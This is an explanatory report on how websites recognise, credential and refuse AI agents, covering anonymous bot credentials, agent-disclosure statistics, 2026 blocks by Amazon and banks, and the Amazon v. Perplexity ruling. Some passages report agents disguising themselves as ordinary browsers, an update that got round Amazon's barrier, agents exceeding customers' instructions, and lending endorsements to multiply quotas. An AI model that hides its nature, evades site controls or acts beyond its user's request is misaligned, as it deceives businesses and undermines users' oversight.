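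An agent's pattern of visits can reveal information about its user even without the instructions. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that visit 70 to 140 domains to answer one question. It assumes an observer, such as an internet provider, who sees which domains the agent contacts and when, but not the pages or the question. From this alone, the paper's attack recovered over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts and, over several sessions, up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Some of the test users were synthetic personas, and a single website gets far less of this data than an internet provider. But websites that used a shared agent label to pool their logs would have similar data, and would also know which pages the agent read.

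Web Bot Auth signatures identify a platform, not its users. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) calls extending them to individual users "an unacceptable privacy risk". But a website can use even a platform's name to discriminate against certain bots. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives the examples of a government site that blocks a bot tracking law enforcement, a housing site that blocks one checking for discrimination, and a shop that blocks price comparison.

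### From an anchor to a usage limit

Rescorla had questioned the Web Bot Auth drafts at the Montreal meeting. The alternative he wrote with Barnes, dated 19 July 2026, is an individual proposal to the IETF and carries a warning that it has not had significant security analysis. It builds on MoLE, a design that Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) describe in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*. The three work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, and Meunier also co-wrote Web Bot Auth. The IETF has given MoLE a mailing list that is not part of any working group.

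The workshop's hosting company first registers the agent with an anchor, an organisation that vets applicants against its own policy. The anchor might check that the company is a registered business or holds a domain name, or it might just charge a $100 fee. The anchor then issues an endorsement, a signed token that the agent keeps.

When the agent first visits the hinge shop, it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing the endorsement itself. The shop learns that this anchor vetted the visitor, and that nobody has already used the same endorsement there in the current period. A company working for the shop could check the proof instead. Rescorla and Barnes call whoever checks it the moderator.

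Without a safeguard, the agent could repeat the proof a thousand times and collect a thousand allowances. Each proof therefore includes a number called a nullifier, which depends on a secret tied to the endorsement, the moderator's domain name and the current period. The same inputs always produce the same number. If the agent's nullifier at the hinge shop is 5180 on Monday (real ones are much longer), it will be the same on Tuesday, and the shop will find it in its records and refuse a second allowance. At a timber merchant the number might be 9327, so the two businesses can't tell that they have the same visitor.

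The underlying protocols don't yet support this fully. In Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier's *MoLE Protocols* (2026), the nullifier for this type of endorsement depends only on the secret and the period, so the shop and the timber merchant would both receive 5180 and could link the visits. Rescorla and Barnes have reported the omission, which they say may prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

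Once the shop accepts the proof, it issues a credential with a usage limit, say 500 requests. It can set different limits for different anchors, but must treat all of one anchor's clients alike. On later visits the agent presents the credential, which takes much less computing than another full proof. The shop checks that the remaining balance is high enough and adjusts it, all without seeing the balance, then returns a replacement credential that it can't recognise next time.

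### What a site can and cannot do

Rescorla and Barnes compare their design with the list of uses that Nottingham drew up for the Web Bot Auth group.

| What the hinge shop wants to do | Does the design support it? |
|---|---|
| Limit each agent's requests | Yes, through the credential |
| Admit only agents that meet a criterion or have joined a payment scheme | Yes, by choosing which anchors to accept |
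| Show agents different pages from people | Possibly, if anchors don't endorse both |
| Block or admit one named agent | Generally no |
| Audit a particular agent's behaviour | No |
| Match a crawler to its name in robots.txt | No |

These gaps are intended to make it harder for sites to single out individual bots. A site could get some of the effect of a blocklist by accepting many specialised anchors, but an anchor with only one client would identify that client as surely as a name would.

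The hidden balance can replace some functions of a log. In the case of the agent that placed and cancelled the same order sixty times, the shop couldn't tell that one agent was responsible unless a Hashed User ID linked the orders, but it could deduct points for each cancellation. If a credential started with 100 points and lost ten per cancellation, the agent would run out after ten cancellations.

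The shop has to penalize an agent while still dealing with it, because the shop sends the new balance with its reply. If it discovers a month later that nobody will pay for 4,000 hinges, it can't find the credential whose balance it should reduce. A refusal might not last either, because the nullifier changes each period and an agent that has lost its credential could use the same endorsement to get a new one when the next period begins. The anchor could stop this by not renewing the endorsement, but the shop can't tell the anchor which client is responsible.

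### Admitting only certified agents

Suppose a law required agents to pass a safety test before they could place orders. The testing body could endorse every agent that passed, and a shop would refuse any agent without an endorsement. The shop could apply this rule without learning who built the agent. If several testing bodies used equivalent standards, an agent could also prove that it had been certified without revealing which of them had certified it.

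But the proof shows only that the visitor has access to an endorsement. The programmer could change his agent after the test, or lend the endorsement to an untested one. An endorsement that names the agent can be misused in the same ways, but a shop that noticed something wrong could report the name to the testing body. If the endorsement were anonymous, the testing body would learn at most that one of the agents it had endorsed was misbehaving.

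Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. Each visitor would send an encrypted share of its anchor's identity. A joint calculation would then show how much abuse came from each anchor's clients, without revealing anything about any single visit. A regulator could use the results to find a careless testing body, but not a careless builder. The MoLE architecture has only a placeholder for this feature.

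Another problem for a rule that applies only to agents is that MoLE lets an agent use its user's own credentials. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that a site then can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the person is visiting. If the office manager's ordinary browsing credential admitted her agent to the shop, the agent wouldn't need a test certificate. Separate anchors for agents would preserve the distinction, but an agent would have little reason to use them if it could use a human's credential instead.

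### Cheap registrations and borrowed endorsements

Rescorla and Barnes concede that a bot can collect several credentials if registration is cheap and the anchor's standards are low. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that a malicious user who can make *X* requests before losing a credential and holds *E* endorsements can make *X* × *E* requests in total. With 500 requests per credential, twenty endorsements would allow 10,000 requests in one period.

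Mozilla proposes tying endorsements to something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a phone number, and limiting how many each person receives. This should deter someone who wants to flood a single small website, but it is less of a deterrent to an attacker with many targets, because one endorsement can earn a credential at every site that trusts the anchor. For example, an attacker who pays a $100 fee and targets a thousand sites spends ten cents per site.

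Clients can also collude. Suppose the workshop's agent visits only the hinge shop, and a florist's agent visits only a flower market. If they lent each other their endorsements, each would have twice the normal allowance at the site it uses, and neither site would receive the same nullifier twice. A moderator that served both sites could remove this advantage by applying one limit across them. But Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that moderators benefit from scale, so this defence favours large companies such as Cloudflare.

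Some attacks would also become harder to notice. In credential stuffing, for example, an attacker tries stolen passwords on one account after another, which a site can spot more easily when it can link the attempts. Rescorla and Barnes reply that sites can keep using IP addresses and other existing signals, but they accept that their own design may not help against such attacks.

### Asking the anchor for a name

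The anchor may well know who its clients are, since it might have checked their company registration. In this design, however, it doesn't know which client visited the shop, so it can't release the right name under a court order, as Chan and colleagues suggested a trusted intermediary might do with names it otherwise kept confidential.

The shop could give the court a nullifier and its records of the credentials that agents presented, and the anchor could supply its list of endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues intend the records to remain unlinkable even if an anchor and a moderator collude, so a court that obtained both sets of records would be unable to link them either.

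The anchor could still be ordered to name everyone it had endorsed. That list would help an investigator if it had five names, but not if it had 50,000. The scheme relies on large groups to protect honest users' privacy, so stronger privacy also makes the list less useful to investigators.

An anchor could make tracing easier by keeping a copy of the secret behind each endorsement. Investigators could then calculate every client's nullifier for the hinge shop and look for matches in the shop's records. They would learn which agents had obtained credentials there, but not which of them ordered the hinges, because the shop can't link a credential's later use to its issue. Keeping these copies would also violate the draft's requirement that anchors and moderators cannot link an endorsement's use to its owner. Any anchor that kept them could run the same search with a shop, without involving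 a court.

Investigators would have to rely on other evidence. The hinge order has a delivery address and perhaps a card payment, and the shop may have logged the agent's IP address. If an agent uses a credential moments after obtaining it, the shop can also guess that the two events are linked. An agent that only copies pages or probes for security holes leaves no delivery address, so anonymous credentials would hamper those investigations more.

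### Anonymous to shops but traceable by the state

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national identity layer in China that hides an agent's owner from businesses but lets the authorities identify the owner. The researchers helped build the system and wrote before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they report no results from its use.

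If the office manager registered an agent of her own, the Ministry of Public Security would verify her identity, partly by checking her face, and create a reference number for her. The State Information Center, a separate government body, would receive the number without her name and link that number to her agent's public key. A shop would see proof that the agent belonged to a verified person and could keep a record of each call. To trace a harmful call, a legal authority would first compel the State Information Center to disclose the agent's reference number, then compel the ministry to match that number to a name.

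This would solve the case that Anonymous Bot Authentication can't handle, but it would considerably weaken privacy. The agent has the same public identifier everywhere, so businesses could combine their records of it, and the tasks it does might reveal who owns it. As He and colleagues also concede, a state able to compel both bodies can identify anyone, no technical control blocks an improper request, and the person traced receives no notice. A victim can find out who is responsible only through the authorities.

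An agent may also be registered under the wrong person's name. The identity check happens only once per person, so a fraudster could pay somebody to pass it and then register any number of agents in that person's name. He and colleagues expect a black market in such identities, like those that other real-name systems have produced.

A cryptographic threshold scheme splits the means to identify an owner among several parties, and enough of them must cooperate to use it. He and colleagues accept that such a scheme would resist abuse better, but say that adopting one would have meant re-engineering China's national authentication service, and that the state would in practice appoint the parties anyway.

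## How often agents identify themselves and how websites responded in 2026

Signatures, tokens and anonymous credentials work only if the agent's operator takes part. At the end of 2025, few makers of well-known agents had documented any way for websites to recognise their agents. In the autumn of 2026, several large companies began turning agents away, often for reasons that better proof of identity would not have addressed.

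### What thirty agents disclosed

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, handle general tasks and be usable by people who can't program. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, for example through heavy search interest or a valuation of at least $1 billion. Twelve of the agents are chat applications, five are browser agents and thirteen are platforms for automating business work.

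Two of the Index's 45 fields concern identity. One records whether an agent tells people other than its user that it is an AI. The other records whether a website can recognise the agent by technical means.

| What the public documents show | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default for disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of access | 16 |
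| A stable user-agent string and published internet addresses | 7 |
| Traffic that resembles an ordinary person's browser | 6 |
| Signed requests | 1 |

The compilers worked from documents and did not test how any agent presents itself to a website. They wrote "None found" where they could find no information, and "None" only where they could confirm that a feature was absent. The 21 agents are therefore those without a documented practice, and some of them may still disclose that they are AI. This number does not fully support the Index's conclusion that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default. The compilers asked the companies for corrections but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

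The entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows that an agent can give a name without being able to prove it. Anthropic had published three user-agent names for its web traffic but no fixed internet addresses, because the traffic came from its service providers' shared addresses. A website could read the name "Claude-User" in a request, but any other sender could use the same name.

The Index counts only one signing agent, ChatGPT Agent, partly because of which products it covers. Three of the first four agents on Cloudflare's signed list (Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser) were not among the 95 products considered. Google and Amazon have also begun to sign some of their agents' traffic. Many of the thirteen business platforms work mainly through connections to a company's own software, so missing information about how they interact with websites matters less than it would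 for a browser agent.

### Counting requests and mistakes

The Index counts products, so it doesn't measure how much traffic is signed. A content delivery network can count the signed requests it receives, but it can only estimate their share of agent traffic because it doesn't know exactly how many unsigned requests came from agents. The number of sites that check signatures is also ambiguous, because Cloudflare checks them for the sites behind its network even if a site's owner has never considered agents.

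Robots.txt files are much easier to count, since anyone can download them. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (September 2026) reports that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites block AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, so it has an interest in the subject. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites fewer than one.

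These figures are about crawlers, and a site that blocks crawlers may still allow an agent running an errand for a customer. But they do show that some websites use a crawler's name to block it, which stops only honest crawlers. If agents followed the same rules, an honest agent would find misinformation sites open more often than reputable ones.

In June 2026, Southern (2026) reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and allow only those on an approved list. A crawler can't get past this block by using an unfamiliar name, though it might still get in if the site doesn't detect that it is a bot.

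None of these counts measures how well websites tell agents from people. To measure that, a researcher would have to send both agents and people to a site, then count how many agents it took for people and how many people it took for agents. Mistaking people for agents can matter a great deal even when it is rare. Suppose the hinge shop has 10,000 visits a day, 200 of them from agents, and its software stops 90% of the agents but also 1% of the people. It would stop 180 agents and 98 people, so more than a third of the visitors it turned away would be human. To turn away fewer people, the shop would have to let more agents through.

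### Amazon and Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and buy things, in September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse off its store, Meta declined, and Amazon blocked it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block on 20 September and gave Amazon's reasons as security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) reported that customers who try to shop with Muse now see a message that an "unauthorised AI agent" is violating terms of use the customers have agreed to.

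Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' credentials and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says this complaint partly conflicts with Meta's assurance at launch that the agent has no direct access to passwords. The two accounts may be compatible. Meta described a system that stores passwords in its cloud and keeps them away from the AI model, which is sensible protection in case the model is hijacked. But Meta's computers would still hold customers' Amazon passwords, and Amazon may object to that.

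Despite the complaint about disclosure, Muse would not have got into Amazon's store by identifying itself. Doing so would only have made it easier for Amazon to refuse. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, as the company argued in a passage of its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity that the blog Educated Guesswork quotes. But Kitson reports that Amazon, which has its own agents, lets no outside agent shop in its store, and an Amazon spokesman said that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

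Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and sponsored listings are of little use to an agent looking for the cheapest hinges. Bishop sees the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Kitson notes that few people let an agent do the actual buying, so refusing agents costs Amazon little for now.

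Amazon recognised Muse and blocked it from its store even though the agent did not identify itself. A company of Amazon's size has the resources to look for one prominent agent, but the hinge shop probably doesn't.

### The banks

On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not admit "just any outside agent" because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) also quotes a spokesperson, who gave a narrower explanation. The spokesperson said JPMorgan refuses agents that try to enter an account by obtaining the customer's banking credentials, but supports data sharing that the customer has authorised through open banking providers, which pass account information to other services.

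If the workshop banked with JPMorgan, its agent could not log in with the office manager's password to pay for hinges, because the bank objects to agents that impersonate the customer. With a signature from Meta, the bank could identify which company's agent was calling, but the agent would still be using the customer's password. The agent might still be able to read the balance through a provider such as Plaid, which Muse uses to collect balances, transactions and investment holdings.

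Identifying agents would also not be enough if they are misreading their instructions. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some agents appeared to have gone beyond what customers had asked for, though Reuters could not immediately verify this. To catch a payment that the customer had not asked for, a bank would need a record of what the customer allowed, or would have to ask the customer.

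Charles Schwab, a large American broker, has confirmed that it also blocks agents from customers' accounts, again citing security. By 23 October the restrictions were common enough that *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) described them as a move by major US banks in general.

In August, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers can use these assistants to analyse their portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades, but they must approve each trade themselves, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. These restrictions limit the damage that even a hijacked assistant could do, so the bank has less need to judge whether each one is trustworthy. This approach seems better than a complete ban for services that can separate harmless actions from dangerous ones,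 although it doesn't help a customer who wants her agent to pay a bill.

### Refusal as a price

The Verge, a technology news site, described the wider pattern in a 17 October report that Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length. The local business review site Yelp had told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets, though the quoted passage gives no reason.

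| Company | What it refuses | Reason given | Would proof of identity be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Outside shopping agents | Security, privacy, lack of transparency | No, it admits none |
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Security | No, they must use another route |
| Charles Schwab | Agents that access accounts | Security | Unclear |
| Delta | Agents that book tickets | None reported | Unclear |
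| Yelp | Agents that have not paid | It licenses its data | No, they must pay |

Yelp's condition is the easiest to satisfy. An agent can read the reviews if its operator pays and not otherwise, and safety testing makes no difference. Identification is useful here mainly for billing, because Yelp needs to recognise the agents whose operators have paid. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, a commentary on the report, suggests that some of the other websites may also be refusing agents as a negotiating position and would admit them for the right fee. Neely considers the banks' security concerns real, and also thinks the web might split into sites that admit agents and sites that don't.

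Meta replied to the blocks on Muse, in Neely's paraphrase, that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. Ginzburg (2026) similarly argues in *If you block an AI agent* that a rejected agent stops sending customers without complaining. Ginzburg runs an AI company and so has an interest in persuading businesses to admit agents.

The argument applies less to Amazon than to a small shop. A customer whose agent can't use Amazon already knows about the site and can order there herself. If the hinge shop refuses her agent, she may never learn that it had what she wanted. Small shops therefore have more to lose by refusing agents, and they also have less money to spend on telling good agents from bad ones.

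Some of Amazon's competitors have decided to admit agents. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites. Shopify, which was blocking agents a year earlier, has opened its network of storefronts to them. If these companies gained enough sales, Amazon's policy would become more expensive, but it's too early to tell whether they will.

### Agents stopped by mistake

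Websites block some agents by mistake rather than as a deliberate policy. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes agents that a site blocks for security or by its own choice from those that it mistakes for scrapers. Neely also writes that some agents set off systems built to stop scraping and fraud, and expects that, as a result, people may face more tests to prove they are human. These mistaken blocks, which neither the site nor the customer wants, have also affected Google's agent.

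Outsiders often can't tell whether a website is blocking agents on purpose. According to The Verge, some users say their agents can no longer access Cars.com or Amtrak's website. The companies might have decided to block agents without announcing it, or new security software might have blocked them by accident. Amazon's message makes its decision clear, so Meta can dispute it and the customer knows to shop without the agent. An agent that gets only endless CAPTCHAs may keep trying, which makes it look even more like an attack.

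Signatures should be most useful in these accidental cases. If the hinge shop wants agents' business but its security software keeps blocking them, a signature lets the software reliably make an exception. At Amazon, the same signature would only confirm that the visitor is one the company has decided to exclude.

### Whether identifying oneself brings access

An operator that cares only about access gains more of it by having its agent identify itself only if the share of sites that refuse the agent when it does so (*r*) is smaller than the share that detect and refuse it when it doesn't (*d*).

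Suppose the workshop's agent compares prices at 100 suppliers. Thirty of them refuse any agent that identifies itself, but only 20 would detect and block one that doesn't. The agent can then see 80 price lists if it hides what it is, but only 70 if it identifies itself. If better detection raised the 20 to 45, hiding would get it only 55. These numbers are invented, and the real ones surely vary a lot between a bank, a newspaper and a small shop.

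The comparison also shows how one site's commercial refusals can weaken another site's safety checks. Each supplier that turns away identified agents to protect its advertising or avoid price comparison raises *r*, which gives operators a reason to stop identifying their agents anywhere. A bank that wants to refuse only dangerous agents then sees fewer agents that identify themselves. No single company has much reason to consider this, because the harm falls mostly on others.

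Whether to identify an agent depends on more than access. An operator that hides its agents may be sued, as Perplexity was, and a customer may lose an account she needs. A large company has a reputation to protect and can sign agreements with individual retailers, as Meta has. The freelance programmer is too small to negotiate with Walmart and has less to fear from a lawsuit because nobody is likely to notice him. He has the weakest reason to identify his agent, and a regulator would have the most trouble finding builders like him.

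Meta seems to expect identification to become worthwhile. It is developing a protocol called Poppy with Sierra, which makes AI customer-service agents. Poppy would let a personal agent identify itself to a company and get the customer's permission for tasks ranging from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage. Poppy could address Amazon's complaint about transparency and perhaps some of the banks' concerns about passwords, but Amazon and the banks would still not have to let Muse in.

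More selective tools could lower *r* without such agreements. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's customers can now act against one abusive account behind a shared agent. A site that can do this has less reason to refuse everyone who uses that agent. But this helps only where the site was worried about abuse, because a site that refuses agents for not looking at advertisements would still refuse the well-behaved ones.

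## Amazon v. Perplexity and the legal force of a refusal

A website can refuse an agent, but the agent may come back in disguise. Amazon asked the US courts to stop one that did, an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for users of Comet, a browser built by the AI search company Perplexity. In August 2026, a federal appeals court decided that Amazon probably could not use anti-hacking law to keep the assistant out.

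### From the first warning to the lawsuit

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves. In November 2024, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop sending agents to shop in its store, and Perplexity agreed, according to a letter Amazon (2025) sent the company a year later. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity again before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store.

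In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's assistant operating in customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity had declined to give the assistant its own user-agent string, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it, according to PPC Land's account of Amazon's complaint. Amazon also alleged that a Perplexity executive had denied that Comet was "agentic", although the company marketed it as such. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October and sued on 4 November.

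Amazon's complaint demanded that Perplexity be transparent when it sent an agent to Amazon and respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent did in customers' private accounts, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025). Amazon called Perplexity's conduct trespass, even if it "involves code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity replied in a blog post that Amazon was using legal threats to bully a smaller company and take choices away from users.

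### Access and authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Among other things, it makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The same conduct is also grounds for a private lawsuit, although a company that sues must usually show a loss of at least $5,000. California's similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), is somewhat broader and also covers causing someone else to access a computer.

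Amazon therefore had to show both that Perplexity accessed its computers and that it did so without authorisation. These are separate points. A man who directs a friend through a building by telephone hasn't entered it himself, even if the owner has banned him.

Most earlier disputes were about authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared it to a gate that is either up or down. Someone who is allowed to open a file doesn't violate the CFAA by using it for a bad purpose, but may violate it by opening a file that is off limits to them. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". The hinge shop's catalogue is public, so the CFAA probably wouldn't help the shop against an agent that only reads its prices.

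Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that used its members' Facebook accounts, with their consent, to send messages. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable because the members' consent was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own.

### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for which Amazon had to show that it would probably win its case. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Perplexity's agents had continued to use customers' password-protected accounts after Amazon's letter and had sent private customer data to Perplexity's servers.

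Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems, and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered the case.

If this reasoning had survived, a service could have told an agent's developer in writing to stay out of its customers' accounts, and any later visit could have been unlawful, whatever the customers wanted. McCarthy's *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026) objects that the district court ignored what was new in the case, namely that the agent acted as the user's representative. The criticism is fair, though Power's members had also asked Power to do what it did.

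### Why the appeals court disagreed

At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The court vacated the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion for a panel that also included Eric Tung and John Hinderaker, as SCC Online (2026) reports.

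The decision depends on how Comet works. Suppose the workshop's office manager asks the assistant to find hinges on Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot of her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which analyse it and send back an instruction, such as which link to click. Her browser, which runs on her own computer, then sends the request to Amazon and receives the response. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

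On this basis, Perplexity argued that its own computers had never entered Amazon's, and compared the assistant to a browser function that fills in a customer's address. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers directed where the assistant went, so the assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

The court first read "whoever" in the statute to mean a person or an organisation. Smith wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court then had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon. Following *Van Buren*, it took access to mean entering a computer system or part of one. The user's browser had done that, so the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help and that Perplexity had not.

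Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had mainly discussed authorisation and had assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook. He found *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case about a browser extension, more similar. The extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and that court declined to treat this as access. Comet's assistant does much more than collect data, but in both cases the company's servers didn't contact the website.

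The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have made people criminals just for using an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, because that law also depends on who accessed the computer or caused the access. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

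Chesney focused on whether Perplexity had permission to access Amazon's systems, while the appeals court focused on whether Perplexity had accessed them at all. Once the appeals court decided that it probably hadn't, Amazon's letter, the technical barrier and the update that evaded it no longer mattered to the claim.

This makes the law easier to apply, but oddly, Perplexity escapes liability because the last message leaves from somebody else's computer, even though Perplexity's servers supply the instructions for using Amazon's site. Other developers can get the same protection by designing their agents to work this way.

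### What the court left open

Smith limited the holding to the meaning of "access" and to the evidence about Comet on Amazon's website. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," he wrote. The court didn't decide whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself access a website, or whether other kinds of claim might succeed.

The law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the appeals court also did not need to decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. It decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two claims, and the lawsuit went back to the district court. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), this was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Courts in other parts of the country may therefore take a different view.

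The court considered only two statutes and one agent design, and its decision does not require any website to let an agent in. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far when it describes retailers and publishers as facing "agent traffic no statute lets them bar".

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). It argued that the panel had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September.

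Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, just after it began to block Meta's agent Muse. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The accusation, which is so far unproven, could still revive the earlier hacking claims. It may mean that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, though this is an inference. If they did, the appeals court's main reason for ruling against Amazon would no longer hold.

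### Agents that run in the cloud

Unlike Comet, many agents contact websites from a company's computer rather than the user's. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and the browsers that Browserbase rents out, for example, run on remote machines. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't cover this arrangement. Ropes & Gray warns that an agent that communicates directly with a website's servers "may yield a different result", and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) also describes a greater risk for such agents.

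A court could well treat a cloud agent like Power's website. Both use a customer's account from computers run by the company providing the service, and *Power Ventures* is still good law. Suppose the hinge shop has told the workshop's hosting company in writing to stop logging in to the workshop's account, but the hosting company logs in anyway. Under *Power Ventures*, the workshop's consent might not protect the hosting company from a claim.

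The hosting company could respond, however, that the workshop accessed the shop using a rented computer. This argument resembles the reasoning in *Cablevision*, a case that Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls in comments on McCarthy's article. A television company recorded programmes for its customers on remote machines, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. *Cablevision* was about copyright, so a court in a hacking case need not follow it.

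Goldman also mentions *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which suggests the opposite. As he understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. A developer that provides an agent and helps it avoid detection may therefore become responsible for what its users do, but nobody yet knows how much help would make it responsible.

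On balance, operators of cloud agents seem to face more legal risk under the CFAA than Perplexity does. This is an inference from the two Ninth Circuit decisions, neither of which involved a cloud-hosted AI agent. If it is right, anti-hacking law helps a service most against the companies it can identify most easily, because cloud hosts have a business to protect and some already sign their requests. It helps much less against an agent in a customer's own browser, which is also the kind a service is most likely to mistake for the customer.

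### Consent, security and users' choices

Amazon has a reasonable argument about consent, since a company that runs a store normally decides who may do business there. Constantin quotes a spokesperson who compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which have to deal openly with the restaurants and airlines they take orders for. Perplexity's supporters would presumably reply that a customer doesn't need a restaurant's agreement to send a friend to collect her dinner.

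Amazon's security argument is harder to dismiss. In its letter, Amazon complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for protecting them. Perplexity also made it harder for Amazon to manage the risk by hiding the assistant. If Amazon knew that an agent was placing an order, it could ask the customer to confirm the order in case somebody had hijacked the agent.

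Amazon also complained in the letter that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way. That may well be true, but customers are well placed to judge whether they mind. Perplexity said Amazon sued to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and its attempts to sell customers more than they came for.

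Major American news publishers supported Amazon. They want the right to block unauthorised agents from their content and object to agents "cloaked as human users", according to *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity* (Tobitt, 2026). Publishers have more at stake than a shop does, since many depend on advertisements that agents don't look at.

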